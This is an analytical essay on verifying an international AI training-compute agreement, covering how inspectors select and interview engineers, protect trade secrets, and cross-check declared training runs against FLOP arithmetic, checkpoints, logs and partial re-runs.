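Inspectors who know how a violation would work can improve on a random draw. Suppose they judge that a secret training run would probably involve some of the 60 people who schedule chips, manage the cluster or lead engineering teams. If five of the ten people who know about the run are in this pool, drawing 30 names from it gives a 97 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. Inspectors can also choose people in response to a discrepancy, for instance by asking to interview whoever was on duty the weekend it occurred.

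But a violator can work out which jobs will attract attention. It may keep the people in those jobs ignorant, or coach them more thoroughly than the rest. If nobody in the pool knows about the violation, all 30 interviews are wasted. Targeting also raises suspicions of espionage, because the people who know most about a company's computing often know its most valuable secrets as well. A government may question repeated requests to interview its five best engineers.

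Splitting the 30 interviews is safer. If inspectors draw 20 names from the pool and ten from the whole list, they have an 88 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five through the pool alone. If they chose the wrong pool, the ten random interviews still give them a 30 percent chance of reaching at least one. The random draw also protects informants. When a tip leads inspectors to a particular technician, they can call her in with the others, and her employer can't tell whether she was a target or was picked at random.

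The inspected party shouldn't be able to control or predict the draw. Inspectors could number the staff list and pick names with a public lottery or jointly rolled dice, which would also let the state confirm that the random part of the selection was really random. They should draw reserves at the same time, so that the company can't replace an absent engineer with someone it chooses.

### When AI agents do the work

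Developers now hand much of their research to AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher.

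OpenAI measured tasks rather than the number of people who understand a project, so these figures don't show how many witnesses have been lost. Someone still chose each task. The kinds of tasks also changed over the period, so the figures may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Still, the trend is bad for interviews because it could leave fewer people to interview. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

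Whom to interview also depends on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). An engineer who watches a training run overnight would be one of the best witnesses to it, because she would remember why it stopped. If an agent watches the run instead and restarts it by itself, there may be nobody who remembers why it stopped.

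A smaller staff is easier to cover because inspectors can interview everyone, but it also offers fewer chances of a slip. If each person independently has a 30 percent chance of revealing a shared secret, interviewing everyone has a 97 percent chance of exposing it when ten people know it, but only 66 percent when three do. Three people can also agree on a story much more easily than ten. Automation also weakens the check on team size, because a list of five engineers is no longer suspicious if each of them directs several AI agents.

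Inspectors may also hear fewer rumors from outside. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal. Buck and Anders also expect that if AI greatly speeds up the leading company's research, the company will become more secretive and gossip will dry up.

Logs of the agents' work could replace some of the missing testimony. Scher and Thiergart mention saving the logs of relevant AI systems as an aid to verification. A good log would contain the instructions an agent received, the commands it ran and the results, in far more detail than an engineer could remember months later. However, logs lack the signs of deception that an interviewer can look for in a person, such as nervousness or an accidental contradiction of a cover story, and the company that keeps them can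 edit them. Inspectors could make the logs more trustworthy by regularly taking a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the files.

The volume of logs is another difficulty. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its own agents in August. The company's automatic review flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. So even the staff responsible for oversight will have read very little of the agents' work. Inspectors would need software to search the logs, and would have to ensure that the company hadn't designed the software to miss things.

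The staff who supervise agents should therefore go near the top of the interview list, including those who set the agents' goals, approve their use of chips or review flagged transcripts. Anthropic has described its Claude model finding a fault in a piece of software, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer whether to put it into use. An inspector could ask that engineer what she approved and what she checked beforehand. She may not know what caused the fault. An honest "I don't know" will become more common as agents do more, so inspectors shouldn't treat it as evasion and can look for the answer in the agent's log instead.

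Outsiders who work inside the company could help identify these supervisors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. This is a voluntary plan by one company, but under a treaty, inspectors could ask for a current list of everyone with authority over agents that can start training runs, and check it against the approvals in the logs.

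Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI agents that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator would then have to remove this behavior or use agents that never had it, which would involve people who could report the violation. But the violator might need only one or two trusted human engineers. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the agents in use had the agreed training, which would again depend on records and on the people who run the agents.

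## How questions are put and secrets protected

Inspectors may have 90 minutes to interview an engineer who worked on a training run and was chosen by lot. They want details they can check, while her government wants to protect her company's secrets. These aims conflict because the questions that best help a witness remember are also the most likely to draw out valuable secrets.

### A fixed core with free follow-ups

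The semi-structured interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed suit verification if each one includes the same core questions as well as free follow-ups. If 30 engineers answer the same question about how a run began, inspectors can compare their answers. A government can also read the core questions before it agrees to them. But a company that knows every question in advance can rehearse every answer. The two sides could therefore agree on the core questions and the subjects that follow-ups may cover, and let the inspector decide how to word the follow-ups.

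Field and colleagues used such a protocol to interview AI researchers. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer read out a statement about consent, recording and anonymity, then asked 14 core questions, with optional follow-ups. The interviewer gave a standard definition of each technical term when it first came up, and ended by asking whether anything important was missing and who else might see things differently. Participants could skip any question and had 48 hours to adjust their answers.

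Inspectors could borrow most of this, especially the definitions, to which they could add one of "from scratch". But each question in an inspection should ask for one fact. One of the existing questions asks how to reduce the risks of automated AI research, which measures are most promising, whether they could do harm and how well they would work. A researcher giving her opinions can safely choose the part that interests her, but an engineer with something to hide would choose the harmless part, and the transcript would still show that she had answered.

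Other suggestions come from work on domestic oversight. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend that an American government agency regularly interview staff at the leading AI companies. They build on a proposal for semi-structured interviews by Wasil, Berglund, Reed and others. Officials would ask about the most impressive capabilities staff have seen, how far AI is speeding up research, which capabilities are most worrying for national security, and the company's safety plans and culture. The interviews are meant to give early warning. American reporting rules at the time required developers to hand over safety test results, but not to report anything alarming that an engineer noticed outside a formal test.

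A government can reasonably put these questions to its own companies. But an inspector from a rival state could hardly ask an engineer to name the most impressive thing her model can do, because the answer might be the most valuable secret she knows. Nor could the inspector check an opinion about safety culture against chip logs. For a treaty, negotiators would have to turn these subjects into narrower questions of fact. For example, an inspector could ask whether the engineer has seen the model complete any task on an agreed list of dangerous tasks, and if so, in which month.

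People in the field talk to interviewers working for governments. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 people in and around AI for a report commissioned by the US State Department. But those people were discussing the risks that worried them, and the interviewers were not checking their employers' declarations.

Interview protocols for AI inspections could start from written guidance in nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, released *Gathering Inspection Information Through Interviews* in 2010. The NRC's *Inspection Manual* also includes a procedure for assessing a plant's safety culture. Inspectors select the requirements that relate to the failings that prompted the inspection, then combine interviews with observation, document reviews and case studies. AI inspectors could similarly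 ask a dozen standard questions on routine visits and an extra set when following up a discrepancy.

### From free account to records

No proposal sets out a timetable for an interview under an AI agreement. One possible plan for 90 minutes is:

| Minutes | Stage | Who hears or sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Opening statement and definitions | Everyone, including the state's observer |
| 5–20 | Free account | Everyone |
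| 20–40 | Specific questions | Everyone |
| 40–50 | Records, with a chance to explain them | Everyone |
| 50–65 | Engineer reads part of the declaration on a supervised computer | Only the engineer sees the screen |
| 65–80 | Private talk | Engineer, inspectors and their interpreter |
| 80–90 | Everyone checks and signs the transcript of the attended part | Everyone |

At this length, 30 interviews take 45 hours, or about three working days for two teams of inspectors.

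In the opening statement, the inspector explains who is in the room, what the interview may cover, who will receive the transcript and how the agreement protects the engineer from reprisal. He also tells her that "I don't know" and "I don't remember" are acceptable answers. Otherwise she may guess to be helpful, and a wrong guess will later look like a discrepancy.

He then asks for a free account: "Please tell us about your work on the March run, from the day you joined it to the day it ended." Nobody interrupts her. A specific question would reveal to her and the observer what the inspectors already know or suspect, and might add a detail to her memory. A free account may also include things no coach thought to prepare, such as a colleague's complaint about having to restart the run on a Sunday.

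Researchers who want unprompted answers also begin with open questions. In the interviews for *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of how AI developers in Europe see privacy risks, participants first described the risks in their own words. The interviewers then presented their own categories and a prepared list of countermeasures. They had also held two pilot interviews to find ambiguous questions. States could run similar pilots by interviewing engineers about a real but harmless training run whose records both sides have already seen. That would show which questions honest people misunderstand.

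After the free account, the inspector asks about times, places, quantities and colleagues, because each answer gives him something to check. He might ask when the Sunday restart took place, which building the chips were in, roughly how many were running and who else was on duty. He can then look up the date in the chip log, enter the quantity in the accounts and ask the colleague for her own version. To protect colleagues' privacy, the engineer could identify them by their numbers on the staff list, since the names of everyone who worked on a project would interest a foreign intelligence service.

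Inspectors should ask for a person's own account before showing her any records. Suppose they ask an engineer when a restart happened, and the chip log shows a Tuesday. If she sees the log first, she will probably say Tuesday, whether she remembers it, trusts the log over her memory or is covering up a separate job that ran on Sunday. If she says Sunday before seeing the log, the inspectors have two independent pieces of evidence. They should then show her the entry and ask whether she can explain the difference. She may have confused two restarts, or the log may use another time zone. This order makes honest people look less reliable than they are, so the interview record should state when she first saw each document.

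Inspectors should never claim to have a record they don't have. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course* (Russano and colleagues) cites research showing that accusatory methods, including lying or bluffing about evidence, can make false confessions more likely. A false confession about a treaty violation could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. The company could also easily expose a bluff, because it often knows which records exist. Inspectors should give little weight to nervousness and hesitation, since nobody has a reliable way to detect lies and an honest engineer has good reason to be nervous in front of foreign officials.

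### What research on interviewing shows

The cognitive interview is the best-studied method for getting more detail from willing witnesses. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* describes its four original memory techniques: witnesses report everything, however trivial; picture the surroundings and their state of mind at the time; recall events in a different order; and describe them from another person's viewpoint. The psychologists Fisher and Geiselman later added social and communication techniques, and police forces now use the method widely.

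*The cognitive interview*, a 1999 meta-analysis by Köhnken and colleagues, combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 participants and 55 comparisons between cognitive and control interviews. Cognitive interviews produced more correct details, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If recall follows a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than about 81 percent of people in control interviews. Incorrect details also increased, but only by 0.28 standard deviations. The share of details that were correct was similar, at 85 percent in cognitive interviews and 82 percent in standard ones.

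Suppose a standard interview produces 100 details, of which 82 are right, and a cognitive interview produces 140, of which 119 are right. The cognitive interview gives an inspector 37 more correct details, but any single detail is only slightly more likely to be true. At 85 percent accuracy, an honest engineer who gives 40 details will get about six wrong, so inspectors who treated every mistake as a sign of deception would suspect nearly everyone they interviewed.

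In *The Cognitive Interview*, a later review of 25 years of research, Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) again found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. People were no more likely to make details up, and older adults benefited more than younger ones.

How much a witness recalls also depends on who is asking. *It Takes Two* paired interviewers and witnesses in a round-robin design to separate the influence of each. Interviewers accounted for 27 percent of the variation in correct details and witnesses for 25 percent. Practice and the choice of crime video made almost no difference. A treaty organization should therefore train its interviewers as seriously as its chip experts. A state with the right to reject individual inspectors could also weaken an inspection by turning away the best interviewers, even if it never refused an interview. Interviewers accounted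 for only 6 percent of the variation in incorrect details and witnesses for 1 percent, so inspectors can infer little about an engineer's general reliability from a few wrong dates.

Inspectors may also need to interview the same person twice. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, gave people who had watched a filmed event two cognitive interviews, two to seven days apart. The second interview increased the total information recalled without lowering overall accuracy. People recalled new details in every version of the experiment, though fewest when the first interview was a week after the film. The experiment suggests that new details in a second interview are normal, though a lawyer might call them a changed story. An interview clause should allow a second meeting within a few days, and inspectors shouldn't hold new details against anyone.

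### Engineers, interpreters and governments

Most of this evidence comes from people recalling a single short event, often a film. An engineer has to recall weeks of repetitive work from several months ago, and may confuse one night shift with another. But Köhnken and colleagues found larger benefits when interviewees had taken part in the event, as the engineer did. She may also remember the night the run crashed more easily than an ordinary day, so inspectors should start from unusual events. Picturing the control room and working backward from the end of the run would probably help her. Describing the night from a colleague's viewpoint seems less useful, because it encourages her to guess what he knew.

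Engineers' memories of a training run may fade before inspectors interview them, but an early written record could reduce this problem. Psychologists have developed a self-administered interview, a form that witnesses complete on their own soon after an event. Engineers could fill in and seal a similar form within a week of finishing any declared training run. Inspectors would open it only if they drew that engineer's name. A company could dictate what its staff wrote, but it would have to do so for everyone and before it knew what the inspectors would find suspicious.

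Trade secrets limit the method more seriously. The instruction to report everything helps witnesses because they stop judging what matters, but an engineer who followed it could reveal how her company trains its models. Inspectors would have to narrow the instruction, for example by asking for everything about when, where and with whom she worked and what went wrong, but nothing about how the training method works. She would then have to filter her memories as she spoke, which the original instruction avoids. This would probably remove some of the benefit, and trials with engineers would have to measure how much.

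*The cognitive interview* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes growing evidence that the method, with some adaptations, could work with people from different cultures. Using an interpreter causes separate problems. If the interpreter speaks after the interviewee, a 15-minute account contains only seven or eight minutes of the interviewee's own words, and the pauses interrupt her train of thought. The interpreter can also turn a vague phrase into a precise one without noticing. A glossary in both languages would help with the terms on which a run's legality depends. Inspectors should also record the original speech so that a second translator can check the important passages.

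The largest difference between the experiments and real inspections is state pressure. The volunteers had no reason to hold anything back, while an engineer may fear for her job or her family. A better interviewing technique helps her remember more but doesn't make it safer for her to talk. It will help most with employees who have no part in a violation and don't realize that something they saw was important. Inspectors will meet many more of these employees than conspirators. With a coached witness, the technique mainly produces more statements that she and her colleagues must then keep consistent with the records.

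### Narrow questions and fixed ranges

Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides publish agreed limits on what an employee may disclose. She could describe a possible violation in general terms and point to information that inspectors should investigate. She could not hand over models, data or code in digital form, except through technology that keeps them confidential. The sides could also agree on a list of what inspectors may ask and tell her. If an inspector pressed her for trade secrets, she could report it to her employer, who could check the question against the list.

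A simple test for each question is whether the answer could change an inspector's view about compliance. The month in which a run began could do so, and so could the origin of the model. The settings that made training more stable could not, even though they might explain why the run went well. Consider two ways of asking where the March model came from:

*Bad:* "You trained it from scratch, didn't you, or did you reuse last year's model, and what made that worthwhile?"

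*Good:* "On the first day, what did the model's parameters start as: random numbers, an earlier model, or something else?"

The bad version uses the lawyers' phrase, which the engineer may understand differently. It also reveals to the observer what the inspectors suspect. The last part asks for a research judgment that a competitor would want, and because there are three questions, she can choose to answer the easiest. The good version asks for one fact in words that the glossary defines. None of the choices sounds like the expected answer, and inspectors can check whichever she picks against the first file the run loaded. If she answers "an earlier model", the inspector can ask whether the company has declared that model, without asking how it was built.

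When inspectors ask about quantities, they can offer ranges to choose from. To find out whether a run broke the post-training limit in the MIRI draft, they need to know whether it used more than 10^23 FLOP, not whether it used 4.8 or 5.1 × 10^23. The ranges should therefore begin and end at the limits in the agreement. Engineers can rarely remember exact figures anyway, so inspectors lose little information by asking for a range at this stage. Compute accounting does need precise figures, but those should come from the declaration and the meters.

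Answering with a range protects a number only if the ranges stay fixed. If an inspector can keep asking whether the figure is above or below some value, each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. Seventeen such questions are enough to find any whole number up to 100,000, because 2^17 is 131,072. The inspector could also spread the questions over 17 engineers, none of whom would notice the pattern. An annex to the agreement should set the ranges for each quantity in advance, and both sides should keep a running list of what inspectors have asked at each company.

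Inspectors' questions can also reveal secrets. If an inspector asks why power use dipped at 2:10 a.m. on March 9, the company learns that the meters can detect a short dip, which would help it hide the next one. An inspector who has just visited a competitor could give away that company's methods by asking whether this one uses them too. Inspectors could instead ask about whole days rather than minutes and keep information from other companies out of their questions. A second inspector who knows all the sources should check before the interview that none of the planned questions points to an informant.

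### The supervised computer

An engineer has to know what a declaration says to notice that it is false. But the company may not want the inspectors to read the most sensitive parts, such as its training code or how it divides its chips among projects. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read these parts on an ordinary personal computer that both sides watch over.

The method relies on a cryptographic hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that could protect the logs of AI agents. A public formula turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different string. With a good formula, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or create a second file with the same string. Inspectors who hold the hash can therefore tell whether a text has changed without ever reading it. The procedure could run as follows:

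1. When the company makes its declaration, it calculates a hash for each confidential section. It gives the inspectors the hashes and keeps the text.
2. Before the interview, the company loads the text onto the computer. It leaves out the model's parameters, which usually need a computing cluster.
3. The inspectors obtain a fresh hash of each section from the computer and compare it with the one they already have.
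4. The engineer reads the sections that concern her own work. An inspector and a company representative stay in the room, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
5. In the private talk that follows, she tells the inspectors whether each statement matches what she knows.

Baker and colleagues outline the loading, the hash check and the supervised reading. Separate hashes for each section and fixed answers in the private talk are additions to their outline. With separate hashes, the engineer doesn't have to see confidential work by other teams.

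The inspectors know that a real employee has read the same text the company submitted. They also know that the company's representative couldn't watch the employee's screen, which makes it harder to intimidate her. The company knows that the inspectors haven't seen the text and that nobody used the computer for anything else.

The engineer's answers can be very short. Suppose her section contains 20 statements, one of which is that the March model started from random numbers. She answers each with "matches", "doesn't match" or "don't know". The 3^20 possible sets of answers amount to about 32 bits of information, as much as four typed letters. If she answers "doesn't match" to the statement about random numbers, the inspectors know which part of the run to repeat without learning anything about the training method.

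Because everyone's text must produce the same hash, the company also can't use the common trick of giving each employee a version with a different small error, then identifying informants by which error the inspectors ask about.

One weakness of the procedure is that a hash can reveal a short or predictable text. If a section says only how many chips a project used, inspectors could calculate the hash of the same sentence with every number up to 100,000 and see which one matches. An ordinary laptop could do this in about a second. To prevent this, the company should add a long random string to each section before calculating the hash, and keep that string with the text.

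Baker and colleagues leave open who supplies the computer, and a dishonest company could install software that calculates the hash from the declared text but shows the engineer different text. Hidden software could also record what she scrolled back to read. Inspectors could instead bring several identical computers, let the company examine some of them, and choose one of the others at random. The chosen computer should have no network connection, and the two sides should erase its storage together afterwards. Every employee should stay at the screen for the full 15 minutes.

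Reading the declaration also teaches the engineer the official story, so her memory is no longer independent of it. This is why she gives her own account before using the computer, and why inspectors should treat anything she says in a second interview with more caution. Baker and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this, in which the employee supplies information that should match the declaration. She could type her answers into the computer, and the software would report only whether they matched. But software can easily flag a difference in wording as a contradiction, so this works better for dates and ranges than for descriptions.

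Neither version of the method helps if an employee knows about the violation and chooses to lie. The method is more useful with employees who know part of the truth and were never told what the company had declared.

### The signed record

While the engineer is at the computer and in the private talk, a typist can prepare the transcript of the attended part. It should include the questions as well as the answers, because a "yes" means little without the exact question. It should also list objections and refusals, when the engineer saw each record, and any definitions she received. If she accidentally mentioned an exact figure outside the agreed scope, the two sides can replace it with the agreed range and note the change.

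The interviewee reads the transcript in her own language, corrects it and signs it. The inspector and the state's observer then sign it too. The signatures confirm what she said, not that it was true. The observer can add a comment but can't change her answers.

Interviewees should also have time to make corrections, because people often remember something after an interview. The 48 hours that Field and colleagues gave their participants would be reasonable. Those participants could adjust an answer before the researchers anonymized the transcript, but inspectors should keep the original answer next to the correction. If an engineer says on Monday that a training run started from an older model and on Wednesday that it started from random numbers, both statements matter, and so does whom she spoke to in between. The two sides could calculate a hash of the signed transcript so that neither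 can later alter its copy unnoticed.

Academic interviewers usually delete recordings once they have a transcript, to protect their participants. Inspectors need to keep theirs in case of a dispute about translation, but they could store them under both sides' seals and open them only when both sides are present. However, inspectors should not record a private talk with an engineer, and should write down as little as possible, perhaps only the numbers of the statements she said were wrong. They should keep those notes themselves and store her name separately.

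## Questions about training runs, checked by arithmetic and run records

A signed transcript is more useful if it contains numbers, dates and names that inspectors can check. In a training run, many of the numbers depend on each other. Inspectors can estimate how much computing a run needs from the model's size and the amount of text it processes, and then estimate how long the run takes from the number of chips. A company that invents a run or alters the details of one has to keep all these figures consistent.

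### What to ask

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which developers measure text. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the training program saves at intervals so that training can resume after a failure.

| Question | What inspectors can check the answer against |
|---|---|
| How many parameters did the model use for each token? | The size of a checkpoint and the code that defines the model |
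| How many tokens did the run process? | Tokens per batch, multiplied by the number of batches in the training log |
| On what dates did the run start and end? | The first and last checkpoints |
| How many chips were working on it at once? | The records of the software that assigns jobs to chips |
| What made the run stop or restart? | The incident log, and gaps in the training log |
| Which runs did the team abandon? | Leftover checkpoints, and chip-hours that produced no finished model |
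| What training did the model receive afterwards? | The checkpoint from which each later stage started |
| Who was on call the last time the run needed a person? | The duty roster and that person's own account |

Engineers would answer the questions about quantities from memory, in coarse ranges, so their answers can reveal only large errors in a declaration. Suppose an engineer on the March run picks 20 to 40 billion parameters and 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The run could then have used between 2.4 × 10^23 and 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The declared 5 × 10^23 fits, but so would a figure half as large.

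### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

For each token, the training program multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the model to find out how to reduce the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how the parameter contributed to it. The total is therefore:

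training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this standard rule to compare open models. Its list shows why inspectors have to ask about both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model from DatologyAI processed 1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Qwen3-8B is the same size but processed 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft would have allowed the DatologyAI run with prior approval and banned the Qwen run.

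The rule works for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, called experts, so the calculation needs the number of active parameters per token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, and it processes 10 trillion tokens. The run takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but putting the total parameter count into the formula gives 2.4 × 10^25. A company could use the larger figure to hide chip-hours that it used on another model. The size of the checkpoint reflects the total parameter count, so inspectors need the code that sets how many experts process each token.

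Reinforcement learning changes the calculation more. In this form of post-training, the model produces answers, a program or another model grades them, and the training program makes the better ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model generates four tokens for each one it trains on, the total per trained token is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter, more than twice what the rule gives. Chips may also sit idle during grading, which adds chip-hours without adding FLOP. Inspectors should therefore ask separately how many tokens the model generated and how many it trained on, and the agreement has to specify whether generation counts toward its limits.

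Simpler kinds of post-training can also involve a lot of generation. For Llama 3, Meta typically had the model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). If the answers are equally long and the program trains on each chosen one once, generation and training together take 26 to 66 operations per parameter for each training token, not counting the model that picks the best answer.

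### Llama 3.1 405B as a worked example

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model is old by current standards, but it is dense and Meta published most of the figures that the calculation needs. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the same total. It also gives speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per chip, depending on the stage of training, or 38 to 43 percent of the chip's top speed. At 400 trillion, the run would take:

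(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 26.3 million chip-hours

That is 67 days on 16,384 chips, the largest number the team used. But Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of the model, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B version. The extra 4.5 million chip-hours would be enough, at the same speed, for about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the MIRI draft's limit for a new model. Meta was under no such limit, but an inspector enforcing a treaty would have to ask about a gap this large.

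Several innocent explanations are available:

| Possible explanation | Chip-hours it could add | Follow-up question | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule leaves out attention, the step that compares tokens with each other | 2.4 million | Does the speed you reported count attention? | The script that calculates the speed |
| The hours include time lost to failures | Up to 2.9 million | Do the hours include time when the job was down? | Job records and the incident log |
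| A later stage on long texts came on top of the 15.6 trillion tokens | 1.4 million | Are the 800 billion tokens of long text part of the 15.6 trillion? | The token count saved with each checkpoint |
| The hours include post-training or failed attempts | Unknown | Which jobs did you add up to get the total? | The list of jobs and their checkpoints |

The figure for attention comes from NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the same model, which list 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens. The rule gives 1.99 × 10^16, so counting attention adds about 9 percent. The figure for failures is based on the Llama team's statement that the chips did useful work more than 90 percent of the time.

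The first three explanations add up to 6.7 million chip-hours, which is more than the gap, so an inspector shouldn't stop at the first plausible answer. If failures explained the whole gap, as an engineer might claim, the chips would have lost about 15 percent of their time, which contradicts the figure of less than 10 percent. The engineer may be right about part of the gap and not know about the rest, since the person who fixes broken jobs isn't usually the one who counts tokens.

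The arithmetic also leaves a wide margin. The run would take 24.5 million chip-hours at the fastest reported speed with no other losses, and 33.6 million at the slowest speed with attention and 10 percent downtime included. The difference is enough for about 13 runs of 10^24 FLOP. A margin of the same relative size on the March run's 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for a run of about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the draft's post-training limit. Inspectors can narrow the margin only by checking each explanation against a record.

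The gaps are relatively larger for the two smaller Llama models in the same model card. The estimates below use 15 trillion tokens for each of them and the same speed as before:

| Model | Estimated chip-hours | Reported chip-hours | Reported ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.3 million | 30.84 million | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.4 million | 7.0 million | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 million | 1.46 million | 2.9 |

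The reported speeds are for the largest model, and smaller models often use chips less efficiently, which may account for all the unexplained hours. Still, the unexplained hours for the 8B model alone could have been enough for a training run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector would ask what speed the smaller models reached and look for it in the training log.

The three reported figures also add up exactly to Meta's total of 39.3 million chip-hours, which leaves no separate entry for experiments. But the Llama team trained many test models, with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, to decide how large the main model should be. The team may have counted those hours elsewhere or left them out as too small to matter. Inspectors could fairly ask where the team counted the test runs, and from the answer they would learn which other jobs might be missing from the declaration.

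### Checkpoints, loss curves and logs

Inspectors can check a checkpoint's file size against the declared number of parameters without opening the file. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes. A file a tenth of that size can't contain the declared model. Checkpoints that the training program saves for restarting are larger because they also include data about recent changes to the parameters. An engineer should be able to explain what the files contain and roughly how often the program saved them.

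The training log records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Its first value can help settle whether the March run started from scratch. A model with random parameters gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. With 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3's vocabulary, that probability is about 1 in 128,000, and the loss is the natural logarithm of 128,000, about 11.8. In NVIDIA's example log for Llama 3.1 405B, the loss is still 11.70 after 50 batches. A model that had already been trained on a large amount of text would start far lower. If the curve for the March run started at 2, it would support the engineer's remark about last year's model.

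A dishonest company could draw a convincing loss curve, since loss typically falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Producing matching checkpoints would be harder, because inspectors can run a checkpoint on fresh text in a secure facility and measure its loss themselves. Real curves also have irregularities caused by deliberate changes to the run. The Llama team doubled the batch size twice, after 252 million and 2.87 trillion tokens, and changed the data mix several times. Code history, the record of who changed the training program and when, should contain each of these changes. If an engineer remembers increasing the batch size in the second week but the code history doesn't show it, inspectors should ask whether she worked on a different run.

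Incident logs are harder to fake well. In 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, the team counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected ones, and others came from memory errors, bad cables and software bugs. If all 16,384 chips were running throughout, one unexpected interruption occurred about every 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the March run should have had about seven unexpected interruptions, and the chance of none would be less than one in a thousand. Newer chips may fail less often, so a clean log wouldn't prove that the company made up the run. But the people on call should be able to explain it.

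Engineers are likely to remember few of these interruptions, because automatic systems handled nearly all of them. The Llama team had to do significant manual work only three times. An engineer asked about restarts in general would therefore often be unable to answer, even if she were honest. Inspectors should ask about the few occasions when somebody had to decide what to do, and compare her account with her colleagues' accounts, the duty roster and the messages they sent at the time.

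A log can also contain details that a forger wouldn't think to include. The Llama team found that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. A genuine speed log from a similar data center might show the same daily pattern, matched to local time. Inspectors can look for this pattern without telling anyone, though better cooling could remove it.

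### Re-running part of a run

The company keeps all these records, so it could still forge a consistent set. Inspectors can make this much harder by repeating some of the computation. Repeating the whole run would be too expensive, and the result might not match even if the company were honest. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, points out that two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different but equally valid parameters. But if inspectors know the exact starting point and the order of the data, they can repeat a few steps and get nearly the same result as the company.

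Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a full inspection scheme around this idea:

1. At random moments, the built-in software of each AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners, check that nobody has tampered with them and read the hashes.
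4. For each hash, the developer has to provide a transcript that leads to the same piece of the model. At first it hands over only a hash of the transcript.
5. The developer loads the full transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the training between some pairs of neighboring checkpoints.
6. If the results are close enough, inspectors use the same cluster to check whether the run followed the rules.

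The random timing prevents the developer from swapping in a harmless model just before the copy. The developer also has to keep transcripts of small runs, because a piece of a model doesn't reveal how large the run was. Supply-chain monitoring keeps the register of chips complete.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine if each chip saved a copy of the model weights about once every ten days. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP) within a month of its end, they would need to examine 243 chips a year at an owner with 1,000 chips. For runs of around 10^25 FLOP and a world stock of 10 million faster chips, they would need to examine about 232,000 a year. That would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. These figures apply only to runs at least twice the size of the limit, because copies saved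 before a run reaches the limit don't show a violation. Negotiators would therefore have to set the inspectors' threshold at half the real limit.

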